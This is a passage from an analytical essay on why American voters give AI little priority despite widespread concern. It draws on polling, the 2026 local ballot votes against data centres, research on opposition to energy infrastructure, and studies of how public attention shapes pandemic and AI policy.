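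Fears about AI and jobs that Gallup counts under unemployment can explain very little of the gap, because unemployment drew only 1% to 3% of mentions between April and October. Even if all those mentions were about AI, the two categories together would reach at most 4%. Saad put the share of workers who fear for their jobs much higher, at 27% in September. Most of those workers evidently don't regard unemployment as the country's main problem today, perhaps because they still have jobs.

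Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down his interstate. He called job losses his main concern about AI. He can picture the harm in detail and expects it to affect him, so the danger isn't abstract or distant to him. But he was answering a question about AI, so we can't tell whether he would have mentioned it to Gallup.

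Anger about AI policy could also be counted in Gallup's largest category, the government and poor leadership. The Associated Press reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the president was letting companies "do whatever they want". If a Gallup interviewer called her, she might well say "the president" without mentioning AI. This effect has no simple upper limit like the one for unemployment, but people had so many other reasons to name the government in 2026 that AI is unlikely to account for much of the category.

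The gap between concern and priority is large for AI, but it looks typical of diffuse risks and may be slightly smaller than the gap for climate change. In March, Americans who worried a great deal about climate change outnumbered those who named the environment as the main problem by more than 80 to one. For AI, people who were very concerned outnumbered those who named technology by about 38 to one. Both ratios are rough because so few people name either subject. For COVID-19, the ratio was only about six to one, even in the quiet early summer of 2021.

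People in other countries may rank AI higher. In a survey of 15 countries by the polling firm Public First, about a third of respondents put AI among their top concerns, more than five times the share of American voters who put it in their top two issues. But "top concerns" is a looser category than "top two issues", and someone can be concerned about AI without wanting a government to put it ahead of housing or healthcare. The comparison therefore can't separate differences between countries from differences between the questions.

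### A popular product and a feared danger

AI gets a lot of attention as a product. Google's chatbot, Gemini, was the top trending search of 2025. About half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, and roughly a quarter used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Labow found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue in the midterm elections. That is several times the share who considered AI one of the election's main issues.

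Public interest in AI's everyday uses, such as help with homework, makes the neglect of its dangers hard to see in counts of searches and news stories. Researchers studying attention to nuclear weapons in the 1980s didn't have this problem, because the weapons had no everyday uses.

SmarterArticles describes a person who reads that a safety researcher puts the odds of extinction above one in ten, mentions it to someone in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to summarise a document. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because the warnings concern systems more powerful than the chatbot, and giving it up would not prevent anyone from building them. Shoppers in the 1970s, by contrast, could stop buying the spray cans that damaged the ozone layer.

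Chatbot use has risen substantially since the summer of 2024, and Americans have become more negative about AI over roughly the same period. In the YouGov poll that SmarterArticles cites, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Good experiences with chatbots evidently haven't stopped concern about AI from growing. They may still affect how much attention people pay to it, because someone who uses AI many times a week has many occasions to think about it, and on nearly all of them nothing bad happens.

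AI companies are also poorly placed to warn the public about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that critics see hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Many people read Hubinger's post as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But someone who thinks AI executives are dishonest may either dismiss their warnings or conclude that such people shouldn't be building dangerous machines.

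### Whether AI is slow-moving

It is common to group AI with climate change as a slow-moving danger that people overlook for that reason. The technology itself is not slow. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the system completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months:

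growth over *t* months = 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

That is roughly tenfold growth in a year (2^3.33 ≈ 10) and a hundredfold in the two years between congressional elections (2^6.67 ≈ 102). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. By contrast, the planet has taken more than a century to warm by a little over 1°C.

However, a time horizon measures what AI can do, not the harm it causes. Nobody knows how long a horizon a system would need to escape human control, or whether the horizon is the right thing to watch. Even if AI improves tenfold in a year, the public still has no date on which to expect trouble. In that sense, the danger from AI still fits the definition of a diffuse risk, even though the technology moves faster than almost anything else governments deal with.

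Americans don't seem to think of AI as slow, either, since 64% of them say it is developing too fast. An impression that there is plenty of time probably isn't what keeps AI off the list of main problems.

Many people may still see little of the progress. According to Axios, many Americans hear companies promise a transformed world but, judging by their own experience, don't understand the excitement. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails already had a good enough tool in 2025, and a model that can do 27 hours of programming polishes them only slightly better. The companies also work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them. Few people follow time horizons, so exponential growth bias is unlikely to be misleading them.

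### The comparison with February 2020

Matt Shumer, an AI investor, wrote "Something Big Is Happening", the essay that got over 100 million views in February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most others thought they were overreacting. Weeks later, offices and schools were closed. Shumer was writing mainly about white-collar jobs, but the comparison applies equally well to the risk of extinction. It implies that low public attention shouldn't reassure people, because attention can stay low until just before a drastic change.

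He is right on that point. The share of Americans naming COVID-19 rose from 13% in early March 2020 to 45% in April, and no one could have predicted that rise from a February poll.

AI's time horizon is growing much more slowly than COVID-19 cases did, though. Early in the pandemic, cases in some countries doubled about every three days, so ten doublings took a month. At 3.6 months each, ten doublings of AI's time horizon take three years. That leaves more time to prepare, but also more time for people to get used to each step and go back to other concerns. In February 2020, anyone who doubted the alarm about the virus could also look at the death count in Wuhan, while there is no comparable figure for extinction risk from AI.

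Public opinion also differed. In late February 2020, people in several European countries put their own risk of catching COVID-19 at 1% or less, whereas in September 2026 nearly three-quarters of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Most of them had heard the warning, or at least found it plausible when a pollster raised it. Shumer's comparison captures the gap between a warning and a change in behaviour, rather than public ignorance of the warning.

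The political scientist John Mueller thinks alarm about AI belongs with earlier predictions of catastrophes that never came. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) lists prominent people who made such predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war.

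Mueller's list helps correct the comparison with February 2020, which picks out a warning that came true and ignores the others. But his list has the opposite bias. It leaves out warnings that proved right, such as those about a pandemic, and some of the predicted wars may have been avoided partly because people took the predictions seriously. A perfect record of failed extinction predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Neither historical comparison can replace an argument about what AI systems are likely to do.

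Other critics object to the motives or effects of the warnings. Stewartson, who once ran an AI games studio, calls them psychological manipulation by an industry that profits from making its products seem mysterious and powerful. Profit might explain why a company would exaggerate, but not why Coxon would resign. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of the apocalypse leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in individuals, and data centres were unpopular both before and after the September warnings.

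Jain suggests a more modest precedent than the pandemic. Polls showed for years that Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion, but they didn't show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. Abortion then reached a record 8% in Gallup's open question. An AI incident that affected ordinary people directly could raise attention just as suddenly and still leave it far below the 45% that the pandemic reached in April 2020. Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to make voters care more about AI.

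## Data centres as a local issue

The voters who put AI last among their reasons for voting in November 2026 also sided against the AI industry in almost every direct vote on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. People can use a model from anywhere, but a data centre takes land, water and electricity from the area around it.

Data centres are a useful test of whether AI gets little attention because its dangers have no location, since they put the same industry near people's homes. The test is flawed, though, because the harm also changes, and fear of a higher electricity bill is quite different from fear of human extinction.

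### The local votes

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local contests on November 3, of which opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including outright bans in California, Florida and Ohio, and rejected 13 measures that would have allowed or endorsed data centres.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) covers 47 ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Opponents won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% voted to overturn the decision, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, 83% voted to lock in a ban. Some votes were much closer.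 Grove City, Ohio, passed a rule requiring a public vote on very large developments with 55%.

Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. The proposal there would have put large industrial projects through an outside review and a public hearing, and by Lundry's count roughly three-quarters of the 430 people who voted turned it down. The wording on the ballot did not mention data centres. Lundry's averages suggest that this mattered:

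| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Planning procedure that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

Voters apparently needed to know that a measure was about data centres, but they didn't need to have a specific project in mind. Advisory votes, which often concerned no particular building, got slightly more support than votes on specific projects, and support dropped sharply only where the ballot left out the words "data center". Lundry concludes that people vote against a data centre they can picture, but the figures support the simpler explanation.

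### Imagined and actual neighbours

Some pollsters have asked about data centres at different distances, which tests the effect of nearness more cleanly than comparing data centres with extinction. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres in the country as a whole, 40% were in favour and 40% against. Opposition rose to 52% for data centres in New Jersey and 65% for one in the voter's own town. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 65% of voters polled in April 2026 opposed data centres in their local area, and nearly three-quarters opposed one near their home.

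National polls in the autumn found similar opposition. EconoTimes reported a late-September Quinnipiac poll in which 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes large majorities against data centres in every Senate battleground. Lundry gives CBS's national figure as 76%, with 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed. Such agreement between the parties is unusual for anything connected with AI.

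Opinions of data centres seem to depend much less on living near one than on imagining one nearby. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, describes a survey by the consulting firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. Bove adds that Pew found similar views among Americans who lived close to one and those who didn't. These findings don't fit well with an explanation based on direct experience. But most existing data centres are in cities, and many are ordinary buildings that the neighbours may never have noticed, so Pew's comparison is weak evidence of what it is like to live beside a new campus of several hundred acres.

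The level of opposition varies a lot between pollsters. In May 2026, Milltown found 38% in favour of a nearby data centre and 34% against, a month after Change Research found 65% against. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) notes that Milltown advises leading AI companies, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that its figures are wrong. Trends within one pollster's series are more reliable, and they all show opposition rising. In Change Research's polls, local opposition rose from 26% in March 2025 to 52% that December and 65% in April 2026.

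### What residents objected to

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, and 10% bills and costs, while 13% expressed general distrust of AI and its industry. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), one respondent feared that "draining our water reserves" would be catastrophic for the region, and another complained about noise and the look of the building.

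Opponents raised similar concerns when Gallup asked an open question in the spring. Half mentioned water, energy, farmland or other resources, and 22% mentioned quality of life, including traffic and property values, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. About a fifth mentioned bills and the cost of living.

Electricity prices rank higher when pollsters suggest them as a concern. In a late-October survey by TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each. Higher bills are a local cost that is easy to imagine, and in University of Houston polling, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise theirs. The increase is less certain than many voters believe. Bove reports that wholesale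 electricity costs have more than doubled in some neighbourhoods with data centres, but that in most of the country storm damage and utilities' own spending have probably raised prices more.

Local groups did much of the organising. Inside Climate News' *A New Unifying Issue* describes a campaign in Indiana to halt new data centres and set electricity rates that protect households. Groups on the left and the right invited its leader to speak. In the first quarter of 2026, opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a monitoring project that Bove cites. By June, local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, who called the movement "very much a bottom up, organic" one.

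### Wind farms, power plants and pylons

Researchers have studied this kind of resistance for decades, mostly to power plants and wind farms. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Leah Stokes examined Ontario, where the provincial government promoted wind power. Climate policy had broad support, but the governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote within about three kilometres of turbines. A policy that benefits everyone but burdens a few places can thus lose votes in those places even if most people support it.

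Derek Bell, Tim Gray and Claire Haggett examined a related puzzle in *The "Social Gap" in Wind Farm Siting Decisions* (2005). Most people in Britain said they supported wind power, but many proposed wind farms failed. The paper suggests three explanations: a vocal minority may dominate planning decisions, supporters may attach conditions that a particular project doesn't meet, or people may want wind farms anywhere but near their own home. The first can't explain the data-centre results, because large majorities voted against data centres by secret ballot. There is some evidence for the other two. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reviews earlier surveys, including Pew's, and concludes that whether people accept data centres depends on the benefits and drawbacks they expect and on local circumstances. The Stockton figures show that people object more the closer the building is.

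*Cheap and Clean* (2014), by Stephen Ansolabehere and David Konisky, argued that Americans judge energy sources mainly by the environmental harm they expect, and less by cost. Ansolabehere later oversaw a Harvard poll that found a similar pattern for data centres. Worries about a community's quality of life counted about twice as much as electricity prices, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). The poll also found less support for data centres than for car factories or warehouses, but more than for petrochemical plants.

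People resist harmless or useful projects too. New York's counties and towns had fewer than a dozen laws restricting solar power in 2023 and roughly 40 in 2024, according to Heatmap, an energy news site. *The American people really hate data centers*, an essay on the website LessWrong, points out that electricity transmission lines are almost as unpopular as coal plants, even though coal plants poison people nearby. Fierce local opposition evidently doesn't require any fear of the technology, since nobody expects solar farms or pylons to escape human control.

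Opposition to data centres may also soften once they are running. Ben Hoen and colleagues surveyed 1,705 people living within five miles of an American wind turbine for *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (2019), and only 8% had a negative view of it. Pew's finding about people who live near data centres is consistent with this, although some of those most bothered by a turbine or a data centre may have moved away.

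### Other explanations for the landslides

A ballot measure is a yes-or-no vote on one subject, so a voter who ranks data centres fourteenth among her concerns can still vote against them without giving up anything on inflation or healthcare. In this respect the measures resemble a pollster's direct question more than Gallup's open one. When voters had to choose between issues in an NBC poll just before the election, only 3% named data centres as the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that even 3% is remarkable for a subject that nobody would have named in 2024.

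Exit polls appear to show much more influence. In NBC's, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. TrueDot tested how far such answers depend on the question by splitting 1,952 voters at random. It asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said they had. Voters are evidently more likely to say an issue influenced them when the pollster assumes that it did.

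Opponents could also choose where to campaign, so the 41 contests are not a random sample of American towns. Residents of a town that wants a data centre have little reason to collect signatures against it. This selection probably explains why opponents rarely lost, but it doesn't explain the size of their majorities. The CBS exit poll covered voters across the country, and its 76% was slightly higher than the 73% that opponents won in the local votes Lundry counted.

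People may vote against data centres because they distrust AI companies, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that many opponents far from any site "consider that stopping data centers is the way to stop AI development". The pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus-group participants call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether they would be used for surveillance (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening affected their vote, while 23% cited the buildings themselves.

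Andy Masley, a blogger who is worried about dangerous AI, thinks the distrust explanation is mostly wrong. He notes that Americans generally like Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and that Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings in polls, even though people who wanted to punish Amazon could oppose them. By his reading of Gallup's open-ended answers, only 14% to 27% of data centre opponents mentioned AI. But he also cites a poll in which AI data centres were clearly less popular than traditional ones, so AI does seem to add to the hostility.

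The LessWrong essay replies that people often don't know why they oppose something, so their stated reasons are a poor guide. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. One way around this is to ask opponents how much money would change their minds, since someone who objects to AI itself should be harder to pay off than someone who expects a higher bill. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who didn't support a local data centre what tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% wanted more than $1 million. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that most objections concern costs that money could make up for, and that a sizeable minority object to something else.

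### Whether the campaigns raise attention to the models

The nearness of data centres therefore seems to have helped turn vague unease into votes, but the votes were mostly about water, power and land. The best available evidence suggests that in the first half of 2026 these disputes did not lead residents to think about the AI models inside the data centres, as campaigners who worry about extinction might hope.

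The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares a survey from February and March with one from June and July. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If the campaigns against data centres had been making people more afraid of AI, at least one of the last two figures should have risen.

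Opposition to a local data centre varies less with AI use than the expectation that AI will harm the country. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Opposition to a local data centre was 64% among the non-users and 60% among the heavy users. Someone can find a chatbot useful and expect good things from AI, but still oppose a data centre nearby.

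Annenberg asked about AI's effects in general, so it could have missed a growing fear of extinction among people who already had a negative view. Its interviews also ended on July 19, before most of the summer's alarming news about AI agents. Gallup's open question covers the later period and supports the same conclusion, because mentions of computers and technology stayed at or below 1% through October, after months of campaigning over data centres.

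Warnings about AI could also be increasing opposition to data centres. Opposition was 65% in the UMass survey in August, before Coxon's resignation, 72% in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks after it, and 76% in the November exit polls. But these pollsters questioned different groups, and opposition had been climbing quickly long before September. A better test would follow residents of towns with and without a campaign, asking both groups before and after it what dangers they associate with AI. No pollster seems to have done this.

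Local campaigns may also fail to lead people on to the larger danger because residents have little reason to keep following the subject once they have won. A town that bans data centres protects its own water and farmland, but the company can train the same model in another county or country.

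## Whether low attention leads to weak policy

Few Americans name AI as a main problem, but this is little evidence of how dangerous AI is, because people can overlook a serious risk as easily as a trivial one. It doesn't show that the risk is underrated either, since governments sometimes deal with dangers that few voters think about. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It met that target only a few years late, although asteroids had never been an election issue.

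Rare disasters get little attention partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill ten million people:

expected deaths a year = 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000

chance of a decade without the disaster = 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

An illness that killed 100,000 people every year would give reporters new deaths to write about every day. A disaster with a 1% chance each year of killing 10 million people has the same expected toll, but about nine decades in ten would pass without one. A politician who serves for four years has a 96% chance of leaving office before it happens.

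Successful prevention is just as hard to see. A programme that halved the yearly chance of a disaster to 0.5% would save 50,000 expected lives a year, but the share of decades without a disaster would rise only from 90% to 95%, so no voter could tell from experience whether the programme had worked.

Pandemics are a real danger of this kind. *Responding to Pandemic Risk* (Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues) cites modelling that puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at roughly 20% over the next decade. It puts average deaths at about 2.5 million a year, comparable to the worst infectious diseases. A 20% chance per decade is about 2.2% a year, so such pandemics would have to kill about 110 million people each, on average, to produce that figure. The annual average therefore depends heavily on rare pandemics far worse than COVID-19, which are the hardest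 to estimate.

There are no past cases from which to calculate the risk of extinction from AI, and experts' estimates differ enormously. So the arithmetic can't show whether AI deserves more attention than it gets, but it does explain why a large danger could still give people almost no occasion to think about it.

### How attention is thought to reach policy

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise it, three things develop separately:

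- Problems: the many conditions that compete for officials' attention.
- Policies: the solutions that experts and campaigners have already worked out.
- Politics: who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe the public mood to be.

When the three come together, a policy window opens, and people with a solution ready can get it onto the government's agenda. The window usually closes soon, so a campaigner who starts drafting a law after a disaster may finish too late.

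Kingdon thought that problems often need a push from a crisis, which he called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to test. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change anything. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new laws, because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation.

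COVID-19 fits the definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it built up over weeks, spread everywhere, and was known to health officials before most of the public had heard of it. It still took over Congress's agenda. They compared outbreaks since 1995 with the number of times members of Congress mentioned emerging diseases, in a model that works roughly like this:

log of expected mentions in a quarter = *a* + *b* × number of cases

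For COVID-19, the coefficient (*b*) was 0.706 for each rise of one standard deviation, or about 1.7 million cases. DeLeo and colleagues read this as a 70% increase in mentions, but if the model uses logarithms, as this kind normally does, mentions roughly doubled (e^0.706 ≈ 2.0). A rise of about eight human cases of bird flu went with about 37% more mentions, and a rise of 685 SARS cases went with about 17% more. Bird flu had infected very few people, so politicians were evidently responding to what it might become.

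Attention to COVID-19 quickly led Congress to pass 11 laws between March and August 2020, ranging from an $8.3 billion health response to a $2 trillion relief package. They paid for treatment, testing, wages and loans, but none was designed to stop the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues were writing during the crisis, when relief was bound to come first. Congress did pass a preparedness law in December 2022, which created a White House office for pandemics.

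### Whether governments follow opinion more closely on salient issues

If voters punish politicians mainly over issues they care about, governments are likely to follow public opinion most closely on those issues. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things.

Congress seems to discuss the problems that concern the public. *Who Leads?* cites research by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner that compared answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem with the share of congressional hearings on the same subjects. Changes in the two were strongly correlated for the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade. But hearings don't necessarily lead to laws, and the correlation could arise because politicians and the public follow the same news.

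Studies of actual policy disagree about whether it follows public opinion more closely on issues that get more attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) examined seven prominent health and immigration issues in the American states. Policy often failed to match what most residents wanted, though states were more likely to move towards the majority's view when the majority was larger. Earlier research on the states had found that policy matched opinion more closely on more prominent issues.

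*Democracy's Denominator* reached a gloomier conclusion. Most studies begin with questions pollsters have asked, so they miss issues that governments decide without anyone polling the public. This study began with hundreds of issues on the national agenda from 1947 to 2000. Public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did, and on highly salient issues that attracted media coverage the relationship was negative. One possible reason is that easy problems get solved and leave the news, while problems that divide the parties remain unsolved and stay in the news. If so, the negative relationship would not show that attention makes governments ignore voters, but it would still be a reason to doubt that attention alone produces the policy voters want.

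### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) that the more the public cares about an issue, the less influence business has over its rules. On the many issues that voters ignore, firms can rely on what he calls quiet politics. They know the technical details and the officials, and they often supply members of the committees that draft the rules. Politicians have little reason to overrule them, because few voters would notice.

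American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a leading business lobby, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. This result may understate business influence. The issues on which all businesses agree tend to be prominent ones, such as taxes, so a study of the Chamber's campaigns would miss many of the obscure rules on which a few firms get their way.

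*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) revisits the theory after a decade of populist politics. Business sometimes won despite public attention. Swiss companies lost referendums on executive pay and immigration, but they defeated an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small family firms. Powerful Danish trade unions also use quiet politics. Culpepper found that business becomes easier to beat when firms disagree. Once it was clear that the British government would impose reforms, banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for itself.

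Culpepper's remedy is news coverage, which can make a government believe that voters are watching. He accepts that the public has limited attention, so coverage can work for only a few issues at a time. It also works less well if voters no longer trust the same news sources.

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics does not predict that the AI industry will simply get what it wants, because the companies disagree about regulation and some of their own staff campaign for stricter rules. AI otherwise seems to fit the theory because it is technical, the companies employ most of the experts, and few voters rank it among the most important issues.

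### Pandemic preparedness after each outbreak

Pandemics are a better test than AI of what happens to policy when attention falls, because there have been several outbreaks and researchers have tracked spending. Governments spend heavily during an outbreak and stop when news coverage fades. The World Bank called this pattern "panic and neglect" in 2017, according to Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect*.

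SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2002–04, but it led the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to revise the International Health Regulations in 2005. The regulations now require governments to report possible international emergencies, and the WHO relied on them when it declared an emergency over COVID-19. In December 2005 Congress, worried about bird flu, approved $3.8 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic.

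In response to the Ebola epidemic of 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money, and in 2016 the White House set up a pandemic unit, which President Trump's administration dissolved in 2018. The emergency spending did not lead to steady support for preparedness abroad. Think Global Health estimates that from 1990 to 2021 donors gave $6.5 billion to help other countries prepare for pandemics, less than 1 percent of health aid.

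US federal grants to help states prepare for health emergencies began on a large scale after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. They fell from $918 million in 2003 to $735 million in 2023, or by about half after inflation, according to Trust for America's Health (2024), a group that lobbies for more public-health funding. HHS's *FY2013 PHEP Funding* gives a lower figure for 2013, about $584 million, but it counts awards rather than the money Congress set aside.

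The White House then asked for $943 million for 2025. The grants stayed at $735 million in both 2025 and 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). Even after a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans, the programme received less than it had after an anthrax attack that killed five, without adjusting for inflation. Congress did spend far more on COVID-19 through emergency laws, but that money was temporary.

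Funding for vaccine research rose and fell more sharply. Fleming, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development*, added up public and charitable grants worth more than $6.7 billion. Most of the yearly totals in the table are calculated from the shares they report. Broad vaccines are meant to protect against future variants or several coronaviruses, so spending on them is the part most clearly aimed at the next pandemic.

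| Year grants began | All coronavirus vaccine research | Broad vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $3.4 billion | about $17 million |
| 2022 | about $500 million | $199 million |
| 2023 | about $500 million | $99 million |
| 2024 | about $115 million | $35 million |
| 2025 | $35 million | $26 million |

Funding for broad vaccines peaked in 2022, a year after Gallup's figure for COVID-19 first dropped to 8%. Spending therefore declined only after attention had first collapsed. Vaccine grants for mpox, a much smaller outbreak, followed the same pattern, falling from about $169 million in 2023 to $32 million in 2025.

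The decline has other possible explanations besides lost attention. The first vaccines worked, and manufacturers can now redesign them quickly, so there was less need for new research. Fleming and colleagues also assign each grant's whole value to the year it began, which makes the peak in spending look higher and the decline steeper than they were. But they still count grant money that the US government cancelled in 2025, so their totals understate the cuts. They also cover only public and charitable funding, and companies may have replaced some of what was lost.

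International aid has fallen too. Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports an estimate of $39.1 billion in health aid for 2025, less than half of the 2021 peak. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) says the United States has largely withdrawn from cooperation on global health, and France, Germany and Britain have cut aid or announced cuts. According to PBS, the Trump administration in 2025 dismantled USAID, the agency that had run much of this work, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the WHO in 2026.

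Those decisions came from a government hostile to foreign aid in general, and a public that still thought about pandemics might not have stopped them. But preparedness had faded as a priority before the cuts began, according to the host of CSIS's discussion *Financing Pandemic Preparedness*. The poorest countries face the highest risks but spend less than a thirtieth as much per person on preparedness as rich countries do, according to OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026).

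Some policy work continued after public attention fell. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, five years after attention to COVID-19 peaked. They left the hardest part, how countries share pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to later talks. Negotiators could keep working without public attention because they already had a mandate, salaries and a timetable. Budgets are more vulnerable to a loss of attention because legislators have to approve them every year.

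It is also unclear how much the missing money would have helped. Think Global Health cites cross-country comparisons in which standard measures of preparedness, such as healthcare capacity, did not predict how well countries coped with COVID-19. Trust in government predicted infections and vaccination better. A country could therefore fund its plans generously and still do badly if people refused to follow them.

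### AI rules from 2023 to 2026

Governments made rules for AI throughout a period in which few voters ranked it as a priority.

| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | EU's AI Act | In force, with duties phased in |
| September 2024 | California bill on catastrophic risks (SB 1047) | Governor vetoed it |
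| July 2025 | Proposed ten-year halt to state AI rules | US Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| September 2025 | California law on transparency (SB 53) | Governor signed it |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Governor signed it |

Neither the AI Act nor the ozone treaty evidently needed public attention to get started. The AI Act was proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of extinction risk from AI. Officials were following a plan to regulate digital products. Similarly, the ozone treaty came out of talks that had begun before the ozone hole made news.

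Biden's order fits Kingdon's account better. It came five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and it required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. Executive orders are easy to revoke, and the next president revoked this one, though public awareness of the danger had probably risen slightly in the meantime.

California offers some support for the quiet politics argument. A 2024 bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. OpenAI, Meta and prominent investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a less demanding law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported that law. This is roughly what Culpepper would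 predict for a technical subject on which businesses are powerful but divided.

The Senate's 2025 vote against a ten-year halt to state AI rules is harder to explain that way. The halt would have suited much of the industry, and few voters were reading the enormous budget bill that contained it. State officials from both parties and children's safety groups had objected to it. Organised opponents can apparently stop a measure without much public attention when they have something of their own to defend, in this case the states' power to make laws.

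The warnings of September 2026 had not led Congress to pass a general law on advanced AI by early December. Two or three months would be very fast for a law on a disputed subject, so this is weak evidence that the warnings failed. Politicians moved sooner on data centres. Mills reports that as the November election approached, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, became more sceptical of new data centres. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, thought this was a response to public resistance, though he had not seen either campaign's polling.

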